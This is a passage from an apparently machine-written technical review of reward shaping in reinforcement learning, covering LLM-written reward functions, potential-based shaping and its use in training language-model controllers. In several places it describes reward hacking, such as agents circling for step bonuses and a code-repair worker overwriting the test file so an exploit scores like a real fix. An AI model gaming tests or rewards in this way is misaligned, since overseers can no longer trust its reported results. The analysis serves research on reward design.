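No controller solved more problems than the worker did alone. The worker solved 0.793 of the problems with a single call, while the best controllers needed 3.42 calls to solve 0.782. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the worker started from the problem description when it worked alone, the controllers started from a faulty program, and the students counted calls differently for the two. Still, a worker that solves about four-fifths of the problems in one call leaves a controller little to add,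 and the students suggest repeating the experiment with a weaker worker.

The students checked progress on the held-out problems during training, so the results could have influenced their choice of settings. They left a separate set of 29 problems unused. One cost-aware run is listed with a score of 0.900, but no whole number of successes out of 29 gives that score. The score may come from the ten-problem sample. The interquartile mean excludes that run, but the upper end of the interval may depend on it.

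These problems hardly affect the main contrast, since a drop from above 0.7 to zero in all five runs is too large to be chance. But the experiment used only one controller design, one worker and one set of bonuses, so it can't show how often such bonuses cause a collapse.

### Bonuses written by a language model

Designers can also ask a language model to write the bonuses. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles such as DoorKey-8×8, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of each puzzle and wrote a reward function in Python, and PPO trained an agent on it for 3,000 episodes. The agents were small networks that acted in the grid directly, without a worker.

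The table shows average success over ten runs. In the "revised" condition, Haiku could rewrite its function up to three times after short trial runs.

| Puzzle | No bonuses | Haiku, first attempt | Haiku, revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

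Bonuses were essential in DoorKey-8×8, where an agent without them almost never reached the goal. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without any.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of Haiku's reward functions for DoorKey-8×8, using five random seeds for each. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance in success (interval 66% to 100%), so retraining with the same bad function would seldom help.

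They found two common faults. One was reward flooding, in which bonuses for ordinary steps outweigh the reward for success. A function that gave 0.02 for every forward step, or a full point for fifty steps, produced an agent that walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. The other was misunderstanding the environment, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

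### Diagnosis and repair

After each trial run of 500 episodes, a program checked for signs of these faults. It warned of reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, and of weak bonuses if the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%. Haiku then received its previous code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes.

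Wang and colleagues give the code from one repair of a reward function on DoorKey-8×8. Haiku's first function gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. An agent could get as much reward from holding the key for 25 steps as from opening the door. The agent trained on this function succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. Haiku then replaced the bonus for holding the key with one for reaching new parts of the grid, which raised the success rate to 67%. Larger bonuses raised it to 78%. The final version removed the exploration bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long, and the agent trained on it succeeded 99% of the time.

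The automatic warnings can't have guided this repair. Success was never below 20%, so neither warning applied. A third check, for stalled learning, required more than 1,000 trial episodes. Haiku had only its code, the results and the standing list, whose first item is not to add bonuses for every step.

Broader comparisons also suggest that the list did much of the work.

| Information for each revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
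|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance in both puzzles. Wang and colleagues then gave three models a full description of the environment and the same advice from the start. Claude Opus 5's first functions led to 91.1% success on DoorKey-8×8 and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and its revised functions raised success to 99.9% on both. Haiku's revisions lowered success on KeyCorridor from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A simple search that wrote two functions, revised both and kept the best one did at least as well as diagnosis with the same number of model calls and episodes.

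Paying for each milestone once, as the list recommends, can still change which policy is best, but it limits the damage. Suppose the bonuses in any episode add up to between 0 and $B$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the terminal reward alone and $\hat\pi$ the best for the terminal reward plus bonuses. Writing $J_R$ and $J_b$ for the expected terminal reward and expected bonuses,

$$J_R(\pi^*) \le J_R(\pi^*) + J_b(\pi^*) \le J_R(\hat\pi) + J_b(\hat\pi) \le J_R(\hat\pi) + B ,$$

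so the bonuses cost at most $B$ in expected terminal reward. If success pays 1 and all the milestones together pay 0.1, the best policy under the combined reward succeeds at most 10 percentage points less often than the best possible policy. The Stanford bonuses could add up to more than 1, so for them the limit rules out nothing. It also says nothing about a policy that training leaves far from the best.

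Comparing average reward with success takes little effort for a prompting policy too, but Wang and colleagues' thresholds wouldn't transfer safely. A code-repair controller that alternates edits and test runs for 20 steps earns 0.20 and never finishes. It would trigger neither the hacking warning, which requires a higher reward, nor the weakness warning, which requires a lower one. The hacking warning can also be wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed it, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs each. In simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success, the program always recorded zero success. It therefore warned of hacking after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Developers of a tutor whose dialogues receive a graded score would need to define success separately before using such a check.

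## Potential-based shaping: the theorem and its conditions

A step bonus can change which policy is best because some behaviours collect more of it than others. Potential-based shaping prevents this by making the total extra reward the same for every policy.

Designers give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a shaping reward on top of its original reward:

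$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward is the change in potential, so the penalty for losing potential equals the reward for regaining it. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The result holds for any potential, even a poorly chosen one.

### The proof

In an episode of three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

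$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0 ,$$

where $\Phi_t$ is short for $\Phi(s_t)$. Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. For $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) .$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy can't influence the starting state, so the expected return with shaping is

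$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

for every policy $\pi$. (In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero instead, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.)

Subtracting the same constant from every return leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, and the best policy that a small network can represent stays the same. This also holds with a KL penalty, because the constant drops out of the penalised objective too. Yi and Song prove the same result for controllers of frozen models, but set all the potentials to zero in their experiments.

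The critic's credits for the `median` repair have this form, with the critic's prediction as the potential. They add up to 0.6, which is the final score (1) minus the critic's first prediction (0.4).

### Two routes through a repair

Suppose a program fails four of its twelve visible tests. The original reward is 1 for submitting a working program and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1$. The designers set the potential to −0.05 times the number of failing tests, and to zero once the episode ends. The software runs the tests after every step to compute the potential. One controller goes straight to the repair.

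| Operation | Failing tests | Potential | Shaping reward | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `inspect` | 4 → 4 | −0.20 → −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| `draft` | 4 → 1 | −0.20 → −0.05 | +0.15 | 0 |
| `revise` | 1 → 0 | −0.05 → 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| `submit` | episode ends | 0 → 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | +0.20 | 1 |

Another breaks ten tests on the way and repairs them again.

| Operation | Failing tests | Potential | Shaping reward | Original reward |
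|---|---|---|---|---|
| `draft` | 4 → 1 | −0.20 → −0.05 | +0.15 | 0 |
| `revise` | 1 → 11 | −0.05 → −0.55 | −0.50 | 0 |
| `revise` | 11 → 1 | −0.55 → −0.05 | +0.50 | 0 |
| `revise` | 1 → 0 | −0.05 → 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| `submit` | episode ends | 0 → 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | +0.20 | 1 |

Both routes return 1.20, whereas the Stanford bonuses would have paid an extra 0.50 for the detour.

A controller that submits the broken program at once also gets 0.20, because `submit` raises the potential from −0.20 to zero. This doesn't favor giving up, since every other route gets the same 0.20 in total from shaping, and a successful repair still scores exactly 1 more than a failure.

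### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward on transitions isn't a difference of potentials, there is some environment in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best.

The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. If every route between the same two states collected the same total bonus, those totals would define a potential. A bonus that has no potential must therefore give a larger total on one route than on another between the same states. If the difference is 0.1, we can build an environment in which these are the only two routes and the one with the smaller bonus earns 0.05 more of the original reward. Adding the bonus then makes the other route optimal. A bonus of 0.1 for running `test` has this effect whenever the test is unnecessary and its computing time reduces the original reward by 0.05.

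The converse means that no other form of bonus is safe for all transition dynamics, as Bahrpeyma (2026) puts it in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Other forms can still be safe in particular tasks, so designers who know more about their environment can use more kinds of bonus. For example, the 0.1 bonus for `test` is harmless if the best action is always better than the others by more than the bonus could ever add.

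For a controller that reads the whole conversation, the converse is weaker than it seems. The controller's state is the full history, so no two routes lead to the same state, and any bonus before the last step can be written as a difference of potentials. For the payment of 0.1 per test, the potential is 0.1 times the number of tests so far. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) confirms that the theorem allows potentials that depend on the history of visited states.

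So for such a controller, the form of the bonus gives no protection during the episode, and all the protection comes from requiring the potential to be zero at the end. A controller that has run twenty tests has a potential of 2, so its bonus for ending the episode must be −2.

### Paying everything back at the end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a nonzero final potential can make an agent prefer the worse of two goals. In its example, the first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a starting potential of zero and no discounting, the agent's total return, including shaping, is 1,000 for the first goal and 110 for the second. If both final potentials are set to zero, the returns are 0 and 100.

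The same mistake could easily occur in the repair example. Suppose the controller can ask for a complete rewrite, which fixes everything 20% of the time and otherwise leaves eleven tests failing, or for a small patch, which always leaves one test failing. The rewrite is better because the patch never succeeds. If the software does not reset the potential when the episode ends, the expected return is −0.04 for the rewrite and 0.15 for the patch. With the reset, it is 0.40 for the rewrite and 0.20 for the patch.

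An episode can also end without `submit`, for example when the controller reaches its step limit or the conversation exceeds the worker's input limit. The potential must be set to zero in those cases too.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that under this condition, if only reaching the goal is rewarded, all episodes that miss it have the same return after shaping. Designers often want a dense reward to distinguish between such episodes. Four failed repairs that end with one, three, six and eleven failing tests all return 0.20, so they are still tied under GRPO.

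Potential-based shaping has no effect on the plain form of GRPO if every step gets the advantage of its whole episode. For example, if shaping changes scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 to 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2, subtracting the mean still gives the same advantages. A reward that ranks failures by how close they came to success must change the ranking of policies, so it can't have the theorem's guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately gives up that guarantee by leaving the final potentials above zero, in the hope of faster learning.

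### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that they can, provided that the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent was there:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t) ,$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $s'$. The cancellation needs only that the amount charged for leaving a state match the amount paid for entering it.

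For a controller that reads a conversation, the potential might be a model's estimate of how likely the conversation is to end well. Suppose the model rates the current conversation at 0.3, but developers retrain it before the next step and it now rates the same conversation at 0.5. The shaping term for the next step must still subtract 0.3. If it subtracts 0.5, the controller loses 0.2 because of the retraining, not because of its own actions. Storing each rating for reuse avoids this problem, as does retraining only between episodes. Storing ratings also helps when a judge model can rate the same conversation differently on each call, because a second call would add noise to every step.

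*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma warns that when an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them again, updating only the arrival potential of a stored step breaks the cancellation. Updating both potentials preserves it, but the reward then changes slightly after every update, and the theorem doesn't cover how these changes affect learning.

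Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that kept changing. An agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the exit. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher in states further from the exit. Over 100 repetitions, the agents in both conditions still learned the shortest route, but they took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

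The shaping reward must also use the same discount $\gamma$ as the training algorithm. Otherwise the potentials no longer cancel, and the policy gains or loses a little reward for each step it spends in a state. This is seldom a problem with language models, since $\gamma$ is usually 1.

### Potentials as starting values

What a potential does to learning is clearest in Q-learning, an older algorithm that keeps a table of values. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm corrects the entry by a fraction of the error, which with shaping is

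$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) .$$

Now take a second learner that gets no shaping reward but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Its error is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)\big) ,$$

which is the same number. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, concludes that the two tables change by the same amounts throughout training. In any one state they differ by the same amount for every action, so learners that choose actions by comparing values behave identically.

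A fixed potential therefore acts as a set of initial value estimates, which the learner gradually revises with experience. (Devlin and Kudenko prove that a changing potential can't be reduced to starting values in this way.) These estimates can still be poor, as the repair example shows. With four failing tests, the potential is −0.20, so the equivalent learner starts by valuing every action at −0.20. It tries `submit`, earns 0 for the broken program and raises its estimate for `submit` towards 0. The other actions are still valued at −0.20, so `submit` now looks best. The learner keeps submitting broken programs until random exploration leads it to a repair.

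Adding 1 to the potential of every unfinished state reverses this. The starting values become 0.80, so after one failed submission lowers the value of `submit`, the learner tries every other action before submitting again. The theorem applies to both potentials, since the constant lowers every policy's return by the same amount. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved the results of shaping with neural networks.

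Conversations seldom repeat word for word, so a prompting policy can't use a table with an entry for each state. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly in small problems, but expects shaping to remain useful where that is impractical.

Many prompting policies also learn without action values. If a policy-gradient algorithm credits each step with the rewards that come after it, and $\gamma = 1$, the shaped credit for step $t$ is

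$$\sum_{k \ge t} (r_k + F_k) = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k - \Phi(s_t) .$$

The potential then acts as a state-dependent baseline. Updates are less noisy when it predicts the final score well and can be noisier when it predicts the score badly, but their average direction doesn't change.

A potential can depend on the action the agent is about to take, for example to favour `test` immediately after an edit. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the bias from such a potential differs between actions, so the agent has to correct for it when it chooses. A controller that reads its history can use a potential based on past actions without this correction, because those actions are already part of its state.

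### Bonuses for exploration

Exploration bonuses, often called intrinsic motivation, reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They usually depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and they can distract it from the task. In a well-known example, an agent stops to watch a television showing random images because it can never predict the next one.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses history-dependent potentials to make such bonuses safe. The agent receives its bonuses until the last step, where the software subtracts all of them, adjusted for discounting. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions. A refined version first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which keeps the final deduction from becoming so large that the agent learns to avoid ending episodes.

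They tested both versions in DoorKey-8×8, the puzzle with the key and the locked door, giving the agent a smaller reward each time it returned to the same position. The table shows how many million training steps the agent needed to reach the goal reliably.

| Reward | Small bonus, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Large bonus, $\gamma = 0.995$ |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration bonus | 2.95 | never |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 | 6.07 |
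| Bonus subtracted at the end | 2.29 | never |
| The same, with the average removed | 1.67 | 1.26 |

With the large bonus, the refined version also produced shorter solutions, averaging 51 steps versus 62 for the ordinary bonus. With the small bonus, the ordinary version was faster. The reported variation is between 16 parallel copies of the puzzle, not separate training runs, so other runs might give different times.

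The subtraction helps only because it comes so late that the agent explores for a while before learning that exploration earns nothing, as Forbes and colleagues explain. In a simple environment, the agent may learn this too early and stop exploring. An algorithm that adds up all the rewards in an episode before each update, as GRPO does, would include the subtraction from the start, so the bonus would produce no exploration.

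The method also failed to help in Montezuma's Revenge, a much harder game in which an agent seldom scores without extensive exploration. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several safe conversions in this game. None did better than the ordinary exploration bonus, even though that bonus can change which policy is best. One conversion reduces the bonus to zero during training, and it is safe only because the agent eventually trains without the bonus.

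Their alternative, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only if it would otherwise change which action is best. It compares the agent's estimates of future task reward with its estimates of future bonuses, and changes the bonus just enough to keep the best actions tied and the others below them. The agent can therefore keep some of its bonuses, and it did better than with the ordinary bonus. Forbes and colleagues prove that some of these safe bonuses aren't differences of potentials, which doesn't contradict the converse because ADOPS tailors the bonus to one environment.

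However, the ideal version of ADOPS uses the true optimal values, and a real agent has only estimates. Early in training, a critic for a prompting policy might have only a few hundred scores to learn from. Its estimates may then be too inaccurate to determine which operation is best, and therefore which bonuses are safe.

### A flawed reward keeps its flaws

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original reward, even if that reward is misspecified. If a worker can edit the test file and the scorer accepts the result, overwriting the file scores 1, the same as a real repair. Shaping raises both scores to 1.20. If overwriting succeeds more often than repair, it is the best policy with or without shaping.

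Shaping can even help the controller find the exploit sooner. When the potential uses the same test file, overwriting it reduces the number of failing tests from four to zero and immediately earns a reward of 0.20, while a real repair may need several steps to earn as much. With a potential based on tests that the worker can't edit, overwriting wouldn't earn this early reward, though it would be just as rewarding in the end.

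A flawed potential is much less dangerous than a flawed score. Suppose the visible tests affect only the potential, and the final score comes from hidden tests that nobody can edit. Deleting the visible tests would raise the potential, but the shaping reward would subtract that gain when the episode ended, and the program would still fail the hidden tests.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't repair a misspecified reward. For example, a tutor might give away answers because it is rewarded only for its student's success. If its designers set the potential to −1 once the tutor reveals a solution, the tutor loses 1 at that moment and gets it back when the dialogue ends. The penalties and gates that reduced leakage in the tutoring experiments worked because their effect on the reward wasn't cancelled later. To change which behaviour is best, designers need a reward that the theorem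 doesn't cover.

### Before training reaches the optimum

Developers stop training long before they can be sure they have the best policy, and shaping affects which policy they have when they stop. With a misspecified reward, a potential that speeds up learning could make true performance peak earlier, or lead the policy past better behaviour to the same exploit. Comparing shaped and unshaped policies after the same number of updates doesn't test the theorem, which is only about how policies rank by return.

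Devlin and Kudenko give an example in which shaping changed the outcome without changing the set of stable solutions. Two agents played a game with a reward of 10 if they coordinated, −10 if they tried and failed, and 5 if they took the safe option. Without shaping, they learned the best joint strategy in fewer than 10% of cases. With random potentials they learned it more often, because the potentials changed what they explored. The shaped agents never settled on a failed attempt to coordinate, which isn't a stable solution with or without shaping. Since the potentials contained no information about the game, this result gives no reason to expect random potentials to help in other games.

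The guarantee also fails if the training software replaces negative rewards with zero, because breaking and repairing ten tests then yields a reward of 0.50 again. A critic with a low $\lambda$ causes a subtler problem. It gives little weight to later shaping rewards, including the final deduction, whereas the proof assumes they all have full weight.

Even when shaping is implemented correctly, a bad potential can make learning very slow. Wiewiora notes that if the initial value estimates are below the true values, the time an agent takes to first reach the goal may be exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, initial estimates above the true values keep this time polynomial.

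For $\Phi$, Ng and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the return the best policy would get from state $s$. If $\Phi$ equals $V^*$, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time, they estimated the value from the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

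For code repair with no step penalties, $V^*$ is the highest achievable probability of eventually fixing the program. The number of failing tests is a poor estimate of $V^*$. A missing import can make all twelve tests fail and take one line to fix, while a program that fails a single test may need a different algorithm. If switching algorithms breaks ten tests before it works, the controller loses 0.50 in reward for making the right choice. Later steps restore the 0.50, but a controller that has learned to avoid the loss will rarely reach them.

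## Potential-based shaping with language models: what happens in practice

The theorem is about how policies rank by expected return, but a training algorithm updates a policy using advantages. A correct potential can speed up learning, have no effect or do harm, depending on how the software computes those advantages.

### Shaping that cancels out

Suppose a model estimates how likely each unfinished repair is to succeed, and the designers of the `median` controller use that estimate as the potential. They set $\gamma = 1$ and make the potential zero once the episode ends. Two attempts at the same bug take three steps each.

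| | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Potential before each step | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| Shaping reward for each step | +0.2, +0.4, −0.9 | +0.3, −0.5, −0.1 |
| Final score | 1 | 0 |
| Return with shaping | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Advantage of the whole episode | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rewards from each step onward | 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.3, −0.6, −0.1 |

In both attempts, the shaping rewards add up to −0.3, which is minus the potential of the starting state. Every episode in a GRPO group shares that starting state, so shaping changes neither the advantages nor the standard deviation that some versions divide by, and estimating the potentials brings no benefit.

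Some variants of GRPO instead credit each step with the rewards that follow it, according to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026). But for a prompter that writes one prompt per episode, shaping contributes only the starting potential. It can then serve at most as a baseline for comparing different tasks, and GRPO already has one.

Shaping can help a controller only if the algorithm credits its steps separately, as in the last row of the table. Each step then gets the final score minus the potential before it. The second step of attempt B, which ruined a promising patch, gets −0.6, while the step before it gets −0.3. The potential acts only as a baseline, so any benefit comes from reduced noise. On a single batch, though, the updates with and without shaping can differ a lot. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that the shaped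 update need not match any reweighting of whole responses.

### Mismatched discounts

Now suppose that the shaping reward uses $\gamma = 0.99$ but the training algorithm adds up rewards without discounting. With a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big) = -\Phi_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi_t .$$

The sum adds 0.99 of each intermediate potential and subtracts all of it, which leaves a charge of one hundredth.

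If the potential stays at 0.5, each extra step reduces the total reward by 0.005, which is an unintended step penalty. A 5-step episode passes through four intermediate states and loses 0.02, while a 40-step episode passes through 39 and loses 0.195. A negative potential has the opposite effect. If the potential is −0.05 for each failing test, a program that fails all twelve tests has a potential of −0.6, and the controller gains 0.006 for each extra step it leaves the program broken.

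These amounts are small next to a reward of 1 for success, but they matter when every attempt fails. Suppose that four attempts fail, two after 5 steps and two after 40, with the potential at 0.5 throughout. Their returns then differ only by the leftover. The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation gives the short failures an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, so the controller learns to give up early on hard bugs.

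The opposite mistake, undiscounted shaping inside a discounted return, reverses both effects.

### Small rewards at full strength

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage normalisation can do. Wang trained Qwen3 models on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the model also predicted features of what it would see next. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the model earned 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. Over an episode these step rewards add up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

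Even so, training collapsed in all eleven runs that combined this reward with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. The 4-billion-parameter model ended with a 1.0% success rate, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. It stayed in familiar situations, where its predictions were always right, until the 50-step limit ended the episode.

The limit on the total gave no protection because the software never used the total. It treated each step as a separate sample and compared its reward with those of up to 200 other steps in the group. When every attempt at a task failed, steps differed mainly in how much the prediction score changed, and dividing by the small standard deviation of those changes produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. The weight of 0.1 cancels in that division because a smaller weight shrinks the standard deviation in proportion. Runs with weights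 of 0.03 and 0.01 also collapsed.

Subtracting the mean without dividing brought success back to 51.6%. Success was 52.6% with the same setting and no prediction reward, so the reward did not help even when it did no harm. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, though the difference between 1% and 50% is far larger than the variation between runs.

Wang explains that the theorem doesn't cover this reward because its potential depends on the policy's own predictions. That dependence alone doesn't necessarily put the reward outside the theorem, since the predictions are part of the episode's history and a potential may depend on history. A clearer problem is that the software never reset the final potential to zero, so the model could keep the reward it had gained by raising the potential. Correcting this might not have prevented the collapse, because the software credited each step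 only with its own reward. Early steps would still have been rewarded for raising the potential, and only the last step would have received the deduction.

### Credit for each turn

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) kept closer to the theorem in *TIPS*. They trained search agents that look up passages over several turns and then answer a question. A frozen copy of the agent computes the log-probability of a correct answer given the conversation so far, and each turn earns a multiple of the change in that log-probability. There is no discounting, and the proof sets the potential to zero after the last turn. With the copy frozen, the potential depends only on the conversation and the question's accepted answers. Xie and colleagues refresh the copy periodically, but the new potential applies only to later episodes.

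They trained with PPO and credited each turn with all the rewards that followed. The table shows the average share of exact answers on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Agent | GRPO | PPO | PPO with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 37.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |

Only the comparison with PPO measures the effect of shaping. The larger agent improved from 8.9% to 17.1% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several searches, but only from 63.7% to 64.3% on TriviaQA. Shaping would have produced no gain with a perfect critic, because the critic would predict the shaped return and subtracting that prediction would remove the potential. The 4.4-point gain therefore probably comes from compensating for an imperfect critic.

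Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, reward nearly the same quantity but don't subtract the final potential. An agent that finds good evidence and then answers wrongly therefore gets more reward than one that finds nothing. This lets the agent learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, which was one of the aims, but it also means the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The method also subtracts the group's average gain from each turn's reward before dividing by the standard deviation, which penalizes turns with below-average gains. With an average gain of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a turn that changes nothing gets a reward of −0.5.

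Crediting individual steps can also take a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, split each solution into six segments, and credited each segment with the change it made to the chance of success. They estimated that chance by having the model finish the solution four times from each cut between segments. After equal numbers of updates, this method led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points. But the extra continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so with equal tokens GRPO made 584 updates while the segment method made 50. GRPO finished 14.3 points ahead with equal tokens and 7.8 points ahead with equal training time. A learned critic used much less compute, but still trailed GRPO by about a point at equal training time.

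A potential like the one in *TIPS* needs no continuations, since a model only has to read the conversation and compute a probability.

### Potentials from pairs of images

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (June 2026), Müller and Kudenko tested potentials from vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Their agents controlled simulated robot arms in seven tasks, such as turning a knob. Every 4,000 steps, the vision-language model judged which camera image in each of 20 pairs showed more progress towards a goal such as "Open a drawer". A small network learned a score from these judgements, and the potential was that score scaled to between 0 and 0.9.

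The model's judgements were poor. They were correct on 48% to 75% of test pairs, depending on the task, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. In four tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of what the images showed.

Shaping still sped up learning in every task, though only slightly in the two where the judgements were no better than chance. Agents that received the learned score itself as a reward, on top of the reward for success, did about as well as the shaped agents in two tasks, but in three others the score interfered with learning. In one of those three, pressing a button, the shaped agents even learned faster than agents with a human-written reward.

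Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a simulated judge of fixed accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Even when every judgement was wrong, the agents eventually outperformed those trained without shaping, though they started more slowly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the potential making the agent explore, regardless of how accurately it tracks progress.

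The guarantee nearly holds in this implementation. The potential depends only on the camera image, which the physical state determines. The learned network always gives the same image the same score, so the vision-language model's inconsistency affects only the network's training. After each round of training, the software recalculates the stored shaping rewards, so both potentials in a stored step come from the same network. Shaping and training both use a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$.

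The final potential is less clear. The paper defines it as zero, but its pseudocode takes the potential of every new state from the network, including the last. This makes little difference here because episodes run for 500 or 280 steps, so a final potential of 0.9 would add at most 0.006 or 0.054, respectively, to the discounted return. An arm that finishes its task by step 50 and holds the object in place gets a discounted return of more than 50. In a short conversation with no discounting, failing to set the final potential to zero would add the full 0.9.

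### Scores for subgoals

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026), Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba describe a language model that plans a list of subgoals and scores how close the agent is to the current one, from 0 to 1. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant. They state that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policies are optimal.

The published formula breaks this guarantee whenever the subgoal changes. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ with subgoal $g$, it pays

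$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g) ,$$

with the same subgoal in both terms. Suppose that $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the agent's score for picking up a key rises from 0.2 to 1.0, which earns it 0.8. The subgoal then becomes opening the door, for which the same state scores only 0.1. The next step subtracts 0.1 instead of 1.0, so the agent keeps 0.9 that a true potential would have taken back. It has received a bonus for completing a subgoal. It could collect the bonus again if a new plan put the key back on the list, and the method asks for new plans at regular intervals. Using the new subgoal in the first term whenever the subgoal changes would restore the cancellation.

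The final potential is also a problem. The proof assumes a task that never ends, but Hounwanou and colleagues checked it on one that does. In their task, an agent can move forward through three states and earn 1 on reaching the last, or return to the start, losing 0.1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a return of 0.71 for moving forward. The return would be −0.10 if the final potential were zero, so their calculation must have left it at 1.

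Moving forward remained the best policy under all four potentials tested, but it wouldn't under every potential. With a potential of −3 everywhere, including the final state, moving forward has a return of 1.47, while going back to the start forever has a return of 2.0. Setting the final state's potential to zero raises the return for moving forward to 3.9, which makes it the best policy again.

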